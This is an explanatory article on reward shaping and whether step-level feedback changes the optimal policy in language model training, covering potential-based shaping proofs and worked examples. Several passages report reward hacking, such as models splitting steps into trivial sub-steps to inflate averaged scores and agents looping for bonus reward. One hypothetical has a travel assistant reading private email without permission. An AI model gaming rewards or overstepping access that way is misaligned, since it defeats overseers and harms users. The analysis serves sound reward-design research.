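# Does step-level feedback change the optimal policy in language model training?

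## What do "step-level feedback" and "optimal policy" mean when a language model is trained?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving its actions numerical rewards and adjusting it so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned from large amounts of text. The model writes answers to prompts, a grader scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to change the model's weights. In the simplest setup, the grader scores only the finished answer. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this setup to train a model that works with images and tools. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

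Step-level feedback scores intermediate steps, such as a line of algebra or a call to a flight-search tool, in addition to the final result. These extra scores may help the model learn the behaviour that already earned the highest final score, or they may make a different behaviour score highest overall.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the standard way to treat this as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt $x$ plus everything written so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$. The action is the next token, $a_t = y_t$. Appending that token gives the next state, and the episode ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible next action in a given state; for a language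 model, these are its output probabilities.

Tokens are convenient for the mathematics but awkward to grade. *TDRM* (2025) treats each new sentence as one action. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes scores for reasoning steps, tool calls and dialogue turns. Here, a "step" means any unit that receives a score.

When a model solves an algebra problem, the state is the problem and the lines written so far, the step is the next line, and nothing outside the model intervenes. When an assistant plans a weekend away, the state also contains whatever its tools return. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained such an assistant with seven tools (searches for flights, hotels, restaurants, attractions and ground transport, a list of cities, and a calculator) and kept the full history of calls and replies in the state.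 The assistant can't determine in advance what a search will return. Zhang (2026) also points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that such an assistant observes only part of the world it acts on.

### Rewards, returns and values

A reward $r_t$ is the number that the trainer attaches to step $t$. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

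The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for a successful booking at turn ten is worth about 0.39 at turn one. Work on language models often uses $\gamma = 1$, as *Hista and Numca* (2026) and Zhu and colleagues do, so a late success counts in full.

An outcome reward is a single score for the finished response or completed task. For the algebra problem, it might be 1 for the right answer. For the trip planner, Zhu and colleagues define success as an itinerary that is in the required format, meets all the user's constraints, and breaks no commonsense ones, for example by including two journeys that overlap in time. A step reward, or process reward, is a score for an intermediate step that the trainer adds to the objective, such as +1 for a correct line of algebra or −1 for a tool call that returns an error. Some systems,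 such as the travel agent in *DeepTravel* (Ning, 2025), check both levels. One verifier checks whether the whole itinerary is feasible, and another compares its details with the tools' replies, turn by turn.

Because nobody can grade every line by hand during training, trainers often use a process reward model (PRM), a model that predicts step scores. It takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and returns a number. Liu and colleagues separate two meanings that this number can have. It can estimate whether the step is correct, or it can estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. These come apart easily: a true but useless line of algebra is correct and brings the answer no closer, and the same goes for a well-formed hotel search in the wrong month. (Human graders supply some of the labels behind such models and automated methods supply others.)

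The chance of eventual success is an instance of value, the expected future return from a state under a given policy. Suppose a model has half finished its algebra and, continuing as it usually does, reaches the right answer 60% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer, the value of that state is 0.6. Now suppose that it writes a useful factorisation five times in eight, after which it succeeds 90% of the time, and makes a sign error three times in eight, after which it succeeds 10% of the time. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state,

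$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

so the factorisation has an advantage of 0.3 and the sign error one of −0.5. For the trip planner, a flight search that raises the chance of a valid itinerary has a positive advantage even if the search itself earns nothing.

The literature uses "process reward" more loosely than these definitions suggest. The planner in *Behavior2Trip* (2026) loses one point over the whole sequence if any tool or memory call returns an error, and Zhu and colleagues use "process-level" for partial credit that the assistant receives only at the end. With $\gamma = 1$, the timing of a reward doesn't affect the return, so it doesn't affect which policy is optimal. But it can matter a good deal for a learning algorithm that has to determine which steps led to the reward.

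### The training objective

The usual objective, in the form that Liu and colleagues give, is expected return minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is than the reference to write each one. Multiplying by the strength $\beta$ converts this into reward points. If the new model is twenty times likelier to write some response, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that response is 0.3. Trainers include the penalty to keep training stable and to preserve abilities the model already has, though Zhu and colleagues left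 it out.

Two algorithms come up often. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raises the probability of actions with a positive estimated advantage and lowers the probability of the others. It clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that moving far in a single update adds little to the training objective. The advantage estimates usually come from a separate value model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) doesn't use a value model. It samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In its basic form, it uses the result as the advantage for every token of the response.

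### Why trainers score steps

An outcome reward is sparse. If a model fails all eight of its attempts at a hard problem, every attempt gets the same reward, and GRPO has no training signal because it relies on differences within the group. Partial credit can provide a signal by giving the failed attempts different rewards.

Even when some attempts succeed, there is still the problem of working out which steps caused the result, known as credit assignment. Zhang reports that solutions run from about 500 tokens for an easy maths problem to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem, and that tool-using agents take 10 to 100 turns or more. In one software-engineering set-up, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the whole episode gets one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it.

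Some developers also want to control the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argued that rewarding each correct step trains a model to follow reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome score may reward a bad process that happens to reach a correct answer. In the reported test, a reward model picked one of many generated solutions to each problem, and it picked correct answers more often when it was trained on step-level feedback than on outcomes. This is good evidence about choosing among finished solutions, but it doesn't show what happens to a language model that trains against such scores.

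### Three meanings of "the optimal policy changes"

A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher on the training objective, and there may be several optimal policies. In this example, a model can answer a maths problem in three ways: a short correct solution, a long correct solution, and a polished argument that ends in the wrong answer. The table gives each response's return, including the outcome reward, under different step scores, with $\beta$ set to zero for now.

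| Step scores added | Short, correct | Long, correct | Polished, wrong | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Either correct one |
| 0.4 in total for every response | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Either correct one |
| Extra for longer working | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Long, correct |
| A great deal for polish | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Polished, wrong |

In the broadest sense, "the optimal policy changes" means that the set of optimal policies differs in any way. Scores for length or polish change the set, but a flat score of 0.4 does not. Theorems about "policy invariance" use this sense. *TACO* (2026) restates the best known of them, from Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, which identifies a form of step reward that leaves the set unchanged.

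A milder possibility is that the new optimal policy was already one of several tied for optimal, and the step scores only break the tie. Rewarding longer working has this effect in the table. It doesn't reduce accuracy, but it might cost more for someone who pays by the token.

Step-level feedback is most harmful when the policy it makes optimal does worse on the outcome, as happens when polish is rewarded more than correctness. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding this. Every policy that is optimal under the step-scored objective is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at every point in the history, the best actions under the step-scored objective are a subset of the best actions for the outcome. The best actions are those with the highest total reward, counting all later rewards under the best possible continuation. A travel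 assistant may therefore do better by making a call with a penalty of 0.1 if the information prevents a larger penalty later, so individual step scores are not enough to identify the optimal policy. An exact tie is also risky. If the polished wrong answer received a total reward of 1.5, it would score the same as the long correct one, and an optimal policy under the step-scored objective could give either.

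With a KL penalty ($\beta$ above zero), the objective favours the mixture of equally rewarded responses that is closest to the reference model, so no tied policies are left to separate using step scores.

### What a training run reaches

All of this concerns the best policy in theory. Wu and colleagues note that their definition of optimal behaviour does not guarantee that training with finite data will achieve it, and the gap can be very large.

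*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that REINFORCE, the basic gradient method from which PPO and GRPO descend, can make the optimal response less likely even as expected reward rises. In the paper's constructed example, the starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six, and the algorithm uses exact gradients, so sampling noise plays no part. Expected reward rises steadily through the first phase of training, but the probability of the optimal response becomes exponentially small because other, merely good responses gain probability instead. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training makes little progress for a long time. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because it must be weak for the model to get near the optimum, and a weak penalty pulls back hard only after the optimal response has become very unlikely.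 The theorem covers only this example. Huang, Jiang and colleagues expect the same in practice, which is plausible, but the proof does not establish it.

In *Planner-R1*, Zhu and colleagues compared three reward schemes: partial credit for each constraint, credit for each whole category of constraints, and a single pass or fail. A plan that satisfies every constraint gets full marks under all three, so the best plans are the same. Yet the 8-billion-parameter model reached a pass rate of 39.9% with partial credit, while three of its five runs collapsed with category credit and all five collapsed with pass or fail. The 32-billion-parameter model passed more than 42% of the time under every scheme.

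Training runs with the same reward can produce models that behave very differently. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) reports two runs with the same reward and settings, starting from independently trained copies of a small model. In one, the share of exactly minimal answers on held-out problems went from 53% to 56%. In the other, it fell to 6% and the reward fell too, so the model got worse at what it was being trained to do. Chance differences like this have to be ruled out before a model's behaviour can be used as evidence that step scores changed the optimal policy.

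### What is at stake for oversight

Suppose a travel assistant can produce a perfect itinerary either by asking the user about dates or by reading private email without permission, and the outcome grader is shown only the itinerary. Both policies are optimal. Step scores that preserve the set of optimal policies will, by definition, leave the email-reading policy optimal, although they might steer a particular run away from it. The scores have to change the optimum to exclude that behaviour. A tie-break is enough here because asking works just as well. If reading the email produced better itineraries, the scores would have to make asking optimal despite its worse outcome.

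If step scores can change the optimal policy, so can errors in those scores. In *ScalePRM* (2025), one reward gave 40% weight to step correctness and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. Models trained on it learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps. Their training reward rose, but their test accuracy was the lowest of the methods compared. Splitting can raise the reward because the step scores are averaged. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one averages 0.75, and splitting the three correct steps into nine trivial ones raises the average to 0.9 without fixing the error.

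## When does adding step rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned the reward on the roughly half of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

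"Reward shaping" means adding rewards to guide learning. A year after the bicycle paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presented the policy invariance theorem mentioned earlier. It also traced some well-known failures of shaping to step rewards that lack the form described in the theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could rise as the distance to the goal falls. The step reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then the discounted new potential minus the old one:

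$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A policy is optimal for the original reward $r$ if and only if it is optimal for $r + F$. This theorem holds for any function $\Phi$ of the state, even a very poor guess about which states are good, provided that $\Phi$ is zero wherever an episode ends. If $\gamma = 1$, every policy must also eventually reach the end of an episode.

To see why it holds, add up the step rewards over an episode with three moves, discounting each one as the return does:

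$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. Only the two ends survive. For an episode of $N$ moves, the sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

With a potential of zero at the end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever happened in between. (If the episode never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero for any bounded potential.)

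Now suppose that the agent is in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows some policy $\pi$. Every possible continuation starts from the same $s$, so shaping lowers the return of every continuation by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The average falls by that amount too:

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Here $Q'$ is the expected return with shaping and $Q$ is the expected return without it. The subtracted term does not contain $a$, so it is the same for every action in a given state. For example, if two actions are worth 10 and 8, a potential of 5 makes them worth 5 and 3, and the first is still better by 2. The best actions in every state therefore stay the same, and so does the set of optimal policies.

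There is another way to reach this result, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses in a lecture on the theorem. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation, under which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

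$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + F(s,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and $Q^* - \Phi$ solves it. Klassen also points out that the identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. For example, a policy whose expected return is two points below the best is still two points below it after shaping.

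### A loop in numbers

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a line of four positions and a goal. The agent starts at position 1 and can move forwards or backwards. Each move earns $-1$, except the last, from position 4 to the goal, which earns 100. Rewards are undiscounted. Going straight to the goal earns $-1-1-1+100 = 97$.

Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each forward move between positions and nothing for backward moves. A forward move now gives a reward of 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so stepping forward and back gains 1 point in total.

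In the potential-based version, positions 1 to 4 have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0. A forward move again gains 3 extra points, but a backward move loses an extra 3, so a trip forward and back loses 2 points, as it did without shaping. The last move earns $100 - 9 = 91$.

| Extra trips forwards and back before reaching the goal | Original return | With 3 points per forward move | With the potential |
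|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| 1 | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| 10 | 77 | 116 | 77 |
| 100 | −103 | 206 | −103 |

With the plain bonus, more circling always increases the return, which can grow forever if there is no time limit. The potential-based bonus doesn't change any return because the starting position has a potential of zero. If that potential were 4, every number in the last column would be 4 lower, but their order would be the same.

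### What can go wrong with any other step reward

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If $F$ does not have the potential-based form, then for some transitions and some original reward, no policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is optimal under the original one.

Such a task is easy to construct. Let $e$ be an ending, with potential zero. If $F$ had the potential-based form, the step reward for moving from any state $s$ to $e$ would be $-\Phi(s)$, so these final rewards would determine all the potentials. For two states $s_1$ and $s_2$, the detour $s_1 \to s_2 \to e$ would then earn the same total step reward as the direct move $s_1 \to e$. If $F$ does not have this form, the totals differ for some pair of states, by

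$$\Delta = F(s_1,s_2) + \gamma F(s_2,e) - F(s_1,e)$$

Now suppose the agent can choose between the detour and the direct move, and the original reward is $\Delta/2$ for the direct move and zero for everything else. If $\Delta$ is positive, the direct move is better by $\Delta/2$ under the original reward, but the detour is better by $\Delta/2$ after shaping. If $\Delta$ is negative, the detour is better by $|\Delta|/2$ under the original reward, but the direct move is better by $|\Delta|/2$ after shaping. For example, if the direct move is originally worth 0.1 more, a step reward of 0.2 for visiting $s_2$ makes the detour optimal instead.

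This argument requires that we can choose the task. Ng and colleagues write in their abstract that other step rewards may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal description of a task by its states, actions, transitions and rewards. The converse does not imply that a given step reward does harm in a given task.

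The line of four positions shows the difference. If the designer adds 1 point for each forward move instead of 3, the added reward is still not potential-based, because a trip forwards and back collects 1 extra point. But the trip also loses 2 points in move penalties, for a net loss of 1, so going straight to the goal remains optimal. Moving back and forth breaks even at a bonus of 2 and gains points above that. A designer who knew the move penalties could therefore use a bonus of 1 safely, but without that knowledge would need the potential-based form to be sure that the optimal policy stayed the same.

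*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives another exception. In a discounted task that never ends, a step reward of any form leaves the optimal policy unchanged if its average over the possible next states is the same for every action in every state, because the agent can't get more of it by choosing different actions. But the designer has to know the transition probabilities to construct such a reward, and one that works for one set of probabilities can change the optimal policy for another.

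For a single known task, the potential-based form is sufficient but not necessary to preserve the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of each task. The known-task case matters for language models because appending a token always has the same effect on the text, so the designer knows at least that part of the transitions.

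### The potential at the end of an episode

People often quote the formula for $F$ without the condition on endings, but the guarantee fails without that condition. Grześ shows this with a starting state that has a potential of 0 and leads to two endings. One ending gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. After shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the ending with no reward. The same happens for every discount above 10/99 (about 0.1).

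The optimal policy can change because of the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ in the telescoped sum. The agent can't change its starting state, but it can increase this term by ending in a state with high potential.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the step reward for the last move to zero, and found that this only shifts the problem back by one state. Without the last step reward, the sum is $\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1}) - \Phi(s_0)$, which still depends on the agent's choice of second-to-last state. The final potential must be zero instead. The step reward for the last move then subtracts the potential the agent had built up on the way, as when the final move on the line earned 91 instead of 100. Removing this deduction breaks the guarantee, though a designer might mistake it for a bug because it penalises the move that completes the task.

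As an exception, all endings can share any constant potential when $\gamma = 1$, because every return changes by the same amount. In Klassen's own version of the line, the goal has a potential of 9, which is harmless because there is only one ending and no discount. With a discount, a shared positive constant favours short episodes, since $\gamma^N$ is larger when $N$ is small.

If a time limit ends an episode, say after 1,000 moves, the potential must also be zero at whatever state the agent has reached. Grześ notes that the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

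The potential assigned to an ending can also cause problems when several agents learn together. The aim is then to preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the theorem to such games and, as Grześ reports, proved both halves of it even when each agent has its own potential. Grześ then describes a two-step game with final payoffs of 10, 9 and −10. Giving the −10 ending a large positive potential makes heading for it an equilibrium, which it was not before.

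### The discount in the formula

The $\gamma$ in $F$ must equal the return's discount factor. The simple difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ looks like a natural measure of progress, but it meets this condition only when $\gamma = 1$.

Suppose an agent is next to the goal, in a state with a potential of 5. It can wait there for no reward or enter the goal for a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Without shaping, entering is better by 1 point. With the correct formula, each turn of waiting earns a reward of $0.9 \times 5 - 5 = -0.5$, which adds up to −5 after discounting if the agent waits forever. Entering earns $1 - 5 = -4$, so it is still better by 1 point.

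With the simple difference, waiting carries no penalty because the potential doesn't change. Entering still earns −4, so the agent waits forever. When $\gamma = 1$, as in much of the work on language models, the two formulas are the same, so this mistake can't occur.

### Potentials that change over time

So far, each state has had a fixed potential. That is a serious restriction if the potential comes from a model that is itself still learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change during training, provided that the designer computes each step reward from the potentials as they were when the agent arrived in each state:

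$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here $t$ is the time of arrival in $s$ and $t'$ is the time of arrival in $s'$. The sum still telescopes, because arriving in a state adds the same number that leaving it subtracts. This leaves only the potential of the first state at the time the agent was there, which the agent's next action can't affect. Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't require the potential to settle before the agent settles on a policy, which some researchers had thought necessary. They demonstrated this with random potentials that never stabilise.

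The step reward is easy to miscalculate when potentials change during training. Suppose that a state has a potential of 2 when the agent arrives, but the learning program revises it to 5 before the agent moves to a state with a potential of 6. With no discount, the correct step reward is $6 - 2 = 4$. If the program uses the revised potential instead, the reward is $6 - 5 = 1$, and later step rewards never cancel the 3-point error. If the agent's behaviour influences the revisions, these errors can change which policy is best.

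A potential can also depend on the policy. The obvious choice is the policy's own value function, $V^\pi$, which gives the expected return from each state. If the trainer holds the potential fixed while comparing policies, the theorem still applies. But if the trainer scores each policy using that policy's own value function as the potential, the shaped return from the start is $V^\pi(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = 0$ for every policy, so the objective can't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

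### Potentials that depend on the action

Experts often want to recommend actions rather than rate states, for example "brake here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to potentials of a state and an action together. In one version, the step reward also depends on the next action, $a'$:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

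The sum telescopes again, but it leaves $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions, so shaping can change their order. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 and the expert gives them potentials of 5 and 0, their shaped values are 5 and 8. The agent would choose the worse action, even though the expert recommended the better one.

To correct for this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing an action. It takes the action with the highest $Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$, which restores the values 10 and 8. An agent that takes the action with the highest shaped value $Q'(s,a)$ may not behave optimally for the original reward.

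### The attempt to turn any advice into a potential

Even with action-dependent potentials, advice is awkward to express. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state, so sets its potential to 1 and all others to 0. Without a discount, taking that action gives a step reward of $0 - 1 = -1$, which discourages it. The expert would much rather specify a reward for each action directly.

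Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to make this possible by having the agent learn the potential from the advice. If $R^\dagger$ is the reward that the expert wants to give, the agent learns a second value function $\Phi$ for the reward $-R^\dagger$, alongside its usual one. Once this has settled, it satisfies

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]$$

Rearranging gives $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')] - \Phi(s,a) = R^\dagger(s,a)$, so the average step reward equals the expert's reward. They also argued that only the initial potential biases which action the agent chooses, so if the potential starts at zero, the agent needs no correction and the optimal policy doesn't change.

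These two claims can't both hold for arbitrary advice. If the step reward equals $R^\dagger$ on average, the agent maximises $r + R^\dagger$, which is what made the bicycle agent ride in circles.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the error in the proof. When the agent compares actions at time $t$, the telescoped sum starts at $t$, so the bias is the current potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$. The initial potential $\Phi_0$ is the right correction only for the first state and action of the run. Starting the potential at zero doesn't remove the bias once the agent has learned a nonzero potential.

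This problem did not show up in the original experiments because the advice was good. On a 20-by-20 grid, the expert rewarded moves to the right and down, towards a goal in the bottom right corner. An agent that received these rewards directly got worse over time as it discovered a loop that accumulated reward, while the agent with the learned potential improved faster than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the speed-up over the agent with no advice.

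Behboudian and colleagues then tried bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, the expert gave 1 point for moving away from it, and the discount was 0.3. An agent next to the goal that retreats and returns forever collects $1/(1 - 0.3^2) \approx 1.10$ in advice, slightly more than the 1 point for finishing. The agent with the learned potential did not converge to the optimal policy, and making it explore more did not help. When they added the current potential back at each choice, the agent found the optimal policy.

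With this correction, the agent learned more slowly from good advice than it did with no advice at all. Behboudian and colleagues explain that good advice makes $\Phi$ increasingly negative. The correction uses the latest value of $\Phi$, which is more negative than the values that shaped the earlier rewards, so it penalises the actions the expert recommended.

Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary values $Q$ from the original reward and learns $\Phi$ from the advice separately. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest

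$$Q_t(s,a) - \xi_t\,\Phi_t(s,a)$$

The minus sign is there because $\Phi$ accumulates the negative of the advice. The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent chooses actions using only the original reward. The agent still found the optimal policy when the advice was bad. With good advice, it learned faster than the agent without advice. The gain was slight on the small grid, but larger on the large grid and on a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

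The speed test was rather favourable to the method, though. On the small grid, the experimenters let bad advice fade over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the schedule that way. A poor choice would not change the optimal policy, but it could waste a lot of training.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

If potential-based shaping doesn't change the goal, it can only help the agent reach it sooner. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note dating from 2003, shows what form this help takes in Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After each move, it compares the old estimate with the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, and corrects part of the difference.

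Take two such learners. One receives potential-based step rewards. The other receives none, but each number in its table starts out higher by the potential of the state. After the same move, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The second learner has $Q + \Phi$ wherever the first has $Q$, so its correction is in proportion to

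$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

The two expressions are equal because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every $a'$ and can move outside the maximum. So as long as the two learners have the same experiences, they make identical corrections and their tables differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change which action has the highest value. It also doesn't affect a softmax, which turns differences between values into probabilities. A learner that always picks the highest value, one that does so most of the time and otherwise acts at random, and one that uses a softmax therefore each behave the same way whether they get the step rewards or the higher starting values.

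A fixed potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects it. For tasks with few enough states to list in a table, Wiewiora recommends using the guess as the table's starting values instead of adding step rewards. He thought shaping might still be useful when states are continuous, such as a rider's position and speed.

The best possible choice of potential is the optimal value function. With $\Phi = V^*$, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent has very little left to learn. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues approximated this for a grid on which each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random direction. They divided the number of squares to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative, so a square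 8 moves from the goal had a potential of −10.

A bad guess can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks in which the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the starting values are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the actions the agent tries turn out worse than their starting values and it switches to untried ones. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, but an agent whose starting values are too low might not find it in a reasonable time.

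The equivalence fails when the potential changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko show that starting values can't account for later changes, so the two learners can begin to choose differently even after identical experiences. For a single agent under the usual conditions for convergence, both learners still end up with an optimal policy. Until then, a designer can keep redirecting exploration by changing the potential, which a fixed table of starting values doesn't allow.

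## What does the condition become for text generation?

In general, the theorem requires a step reward to be a difference between potentials, and the potential to be zero at every ending (or, with no discount, the same constant at every ending). When a language model writes text without using tools, every step reward already meets the first requirement, so only the second needs to be tested, by adding up the step scores of finished responses.

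### Why every step reward on text is a potential difference

Each action adds a token to the text, so the text only gets longer and the model never returns to an earlier state. Each state also has only one possible history, because the previous state must be the same text without its last token.

Now let the potential of a state be the score so far, meaning the sum of all the step rewards that the text has earned up to that point:

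$$\Phi(s_t) = F(s_0,s_1) + F(s_1,s_2) + \dots + F(s_{t-1},s_t), \qquad \Phi(s_0) = 0$$

Only one route leads to each state, so each state has exactly one score so far. With no discount, the next step reward is simply the amount by which the score so far goes up:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

For example, if three lines of algebra score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the potentials are 0, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.9, and the differences between consecutive potentials are the original scores. If the grader scores whole lines, the last token of each line gets the score and the other tokens get zero.

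The same construction fails for the bicycle. A rider can reach the same spot at the same speed by going straight there or by circling first, and can earn a different total reward each way, so the spot has no single running total. A language model can also repeat itself, for example by checking the same sum five times, but each repetition lengthens the text and so creates a new state. Rewarding repetition is therefore consistent with the formula, but it increases the final score.

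Showing that a step reward for text is a difference of potentials therefore does not establish whether it is safe. *TACO* describes the step signal for its tool-using agent as such a difference, where the potential at each point is the outcome score of an answer probed there. The guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end, a condition *TACO* includes in its statement of the theorem. *TACO* also cautions that the theorem supports only the form of the signal, because in practice the method applies the signal to whole trajectories and normalises it within a group, as GRPO does.

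### The total step score must be the same for every response

At the end of a response $y$, the score so far is the total step score, $S(y)$, so the return is the outcome reward plus this total, $R(y) + S(y)$. With no discount, step rewards leave the set of optimal policies unchanged for every possible outcome reward if and only if $S(y)$ is the same for all complete responses to a prompt. The total can differ between prompts because the model doesn't choose its prompt.

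If every response has the same total step score, adding the step scores leaves their order unchanged. Conversely, suppose $S(y_1)$ exceeds $S(y_2)$ by $d$. Some outcome reward gives $y_2$ an advantage of $d/2$ over $y_1$ and gives every other response too low a reward to be best, with or without the step scores. Then $y_2$ is best on the outcome reward alone, but $y_1$ leads it by $d/2$ once the step scores are added.

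The second half of this proof assumes that outcome rewards can differ by small amounts, which they can't under a pass-or-fail grader. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the step-score totals of two responses differ by 0.2, the step scores can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. But two correct responses that used to tie now score differently if their totals differ. Equal totals are therefore still necessary to keep the set of optimal policies unchanged, although small differences do less harm.

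*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves a corresponding result for a much wider class of tasks. It calls a reward "conservative" if any two infinite trajectories from the same starting state have the same return. The term comes from physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill against gravity depends only on the start and end points. Conservative step rewards always preserve the optimal policies. The converse holds if different actions can lead to the different possible next states, which is true of text because each token produces its own next state. The paper's proof covers discounted returns, with a discount below 1, while the short proof above covers the undiscounted case.

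Ordinary scoring schemes rarely meet this condition. If every sound line earns 0.9, a solution with eight sound lines has a higher total than one with three. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that a language model designs for other learning programs, where repeated bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay the ending. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which trajectory is best. In text generation, a response that reaches the milestone has a higher total than one that doesn't.

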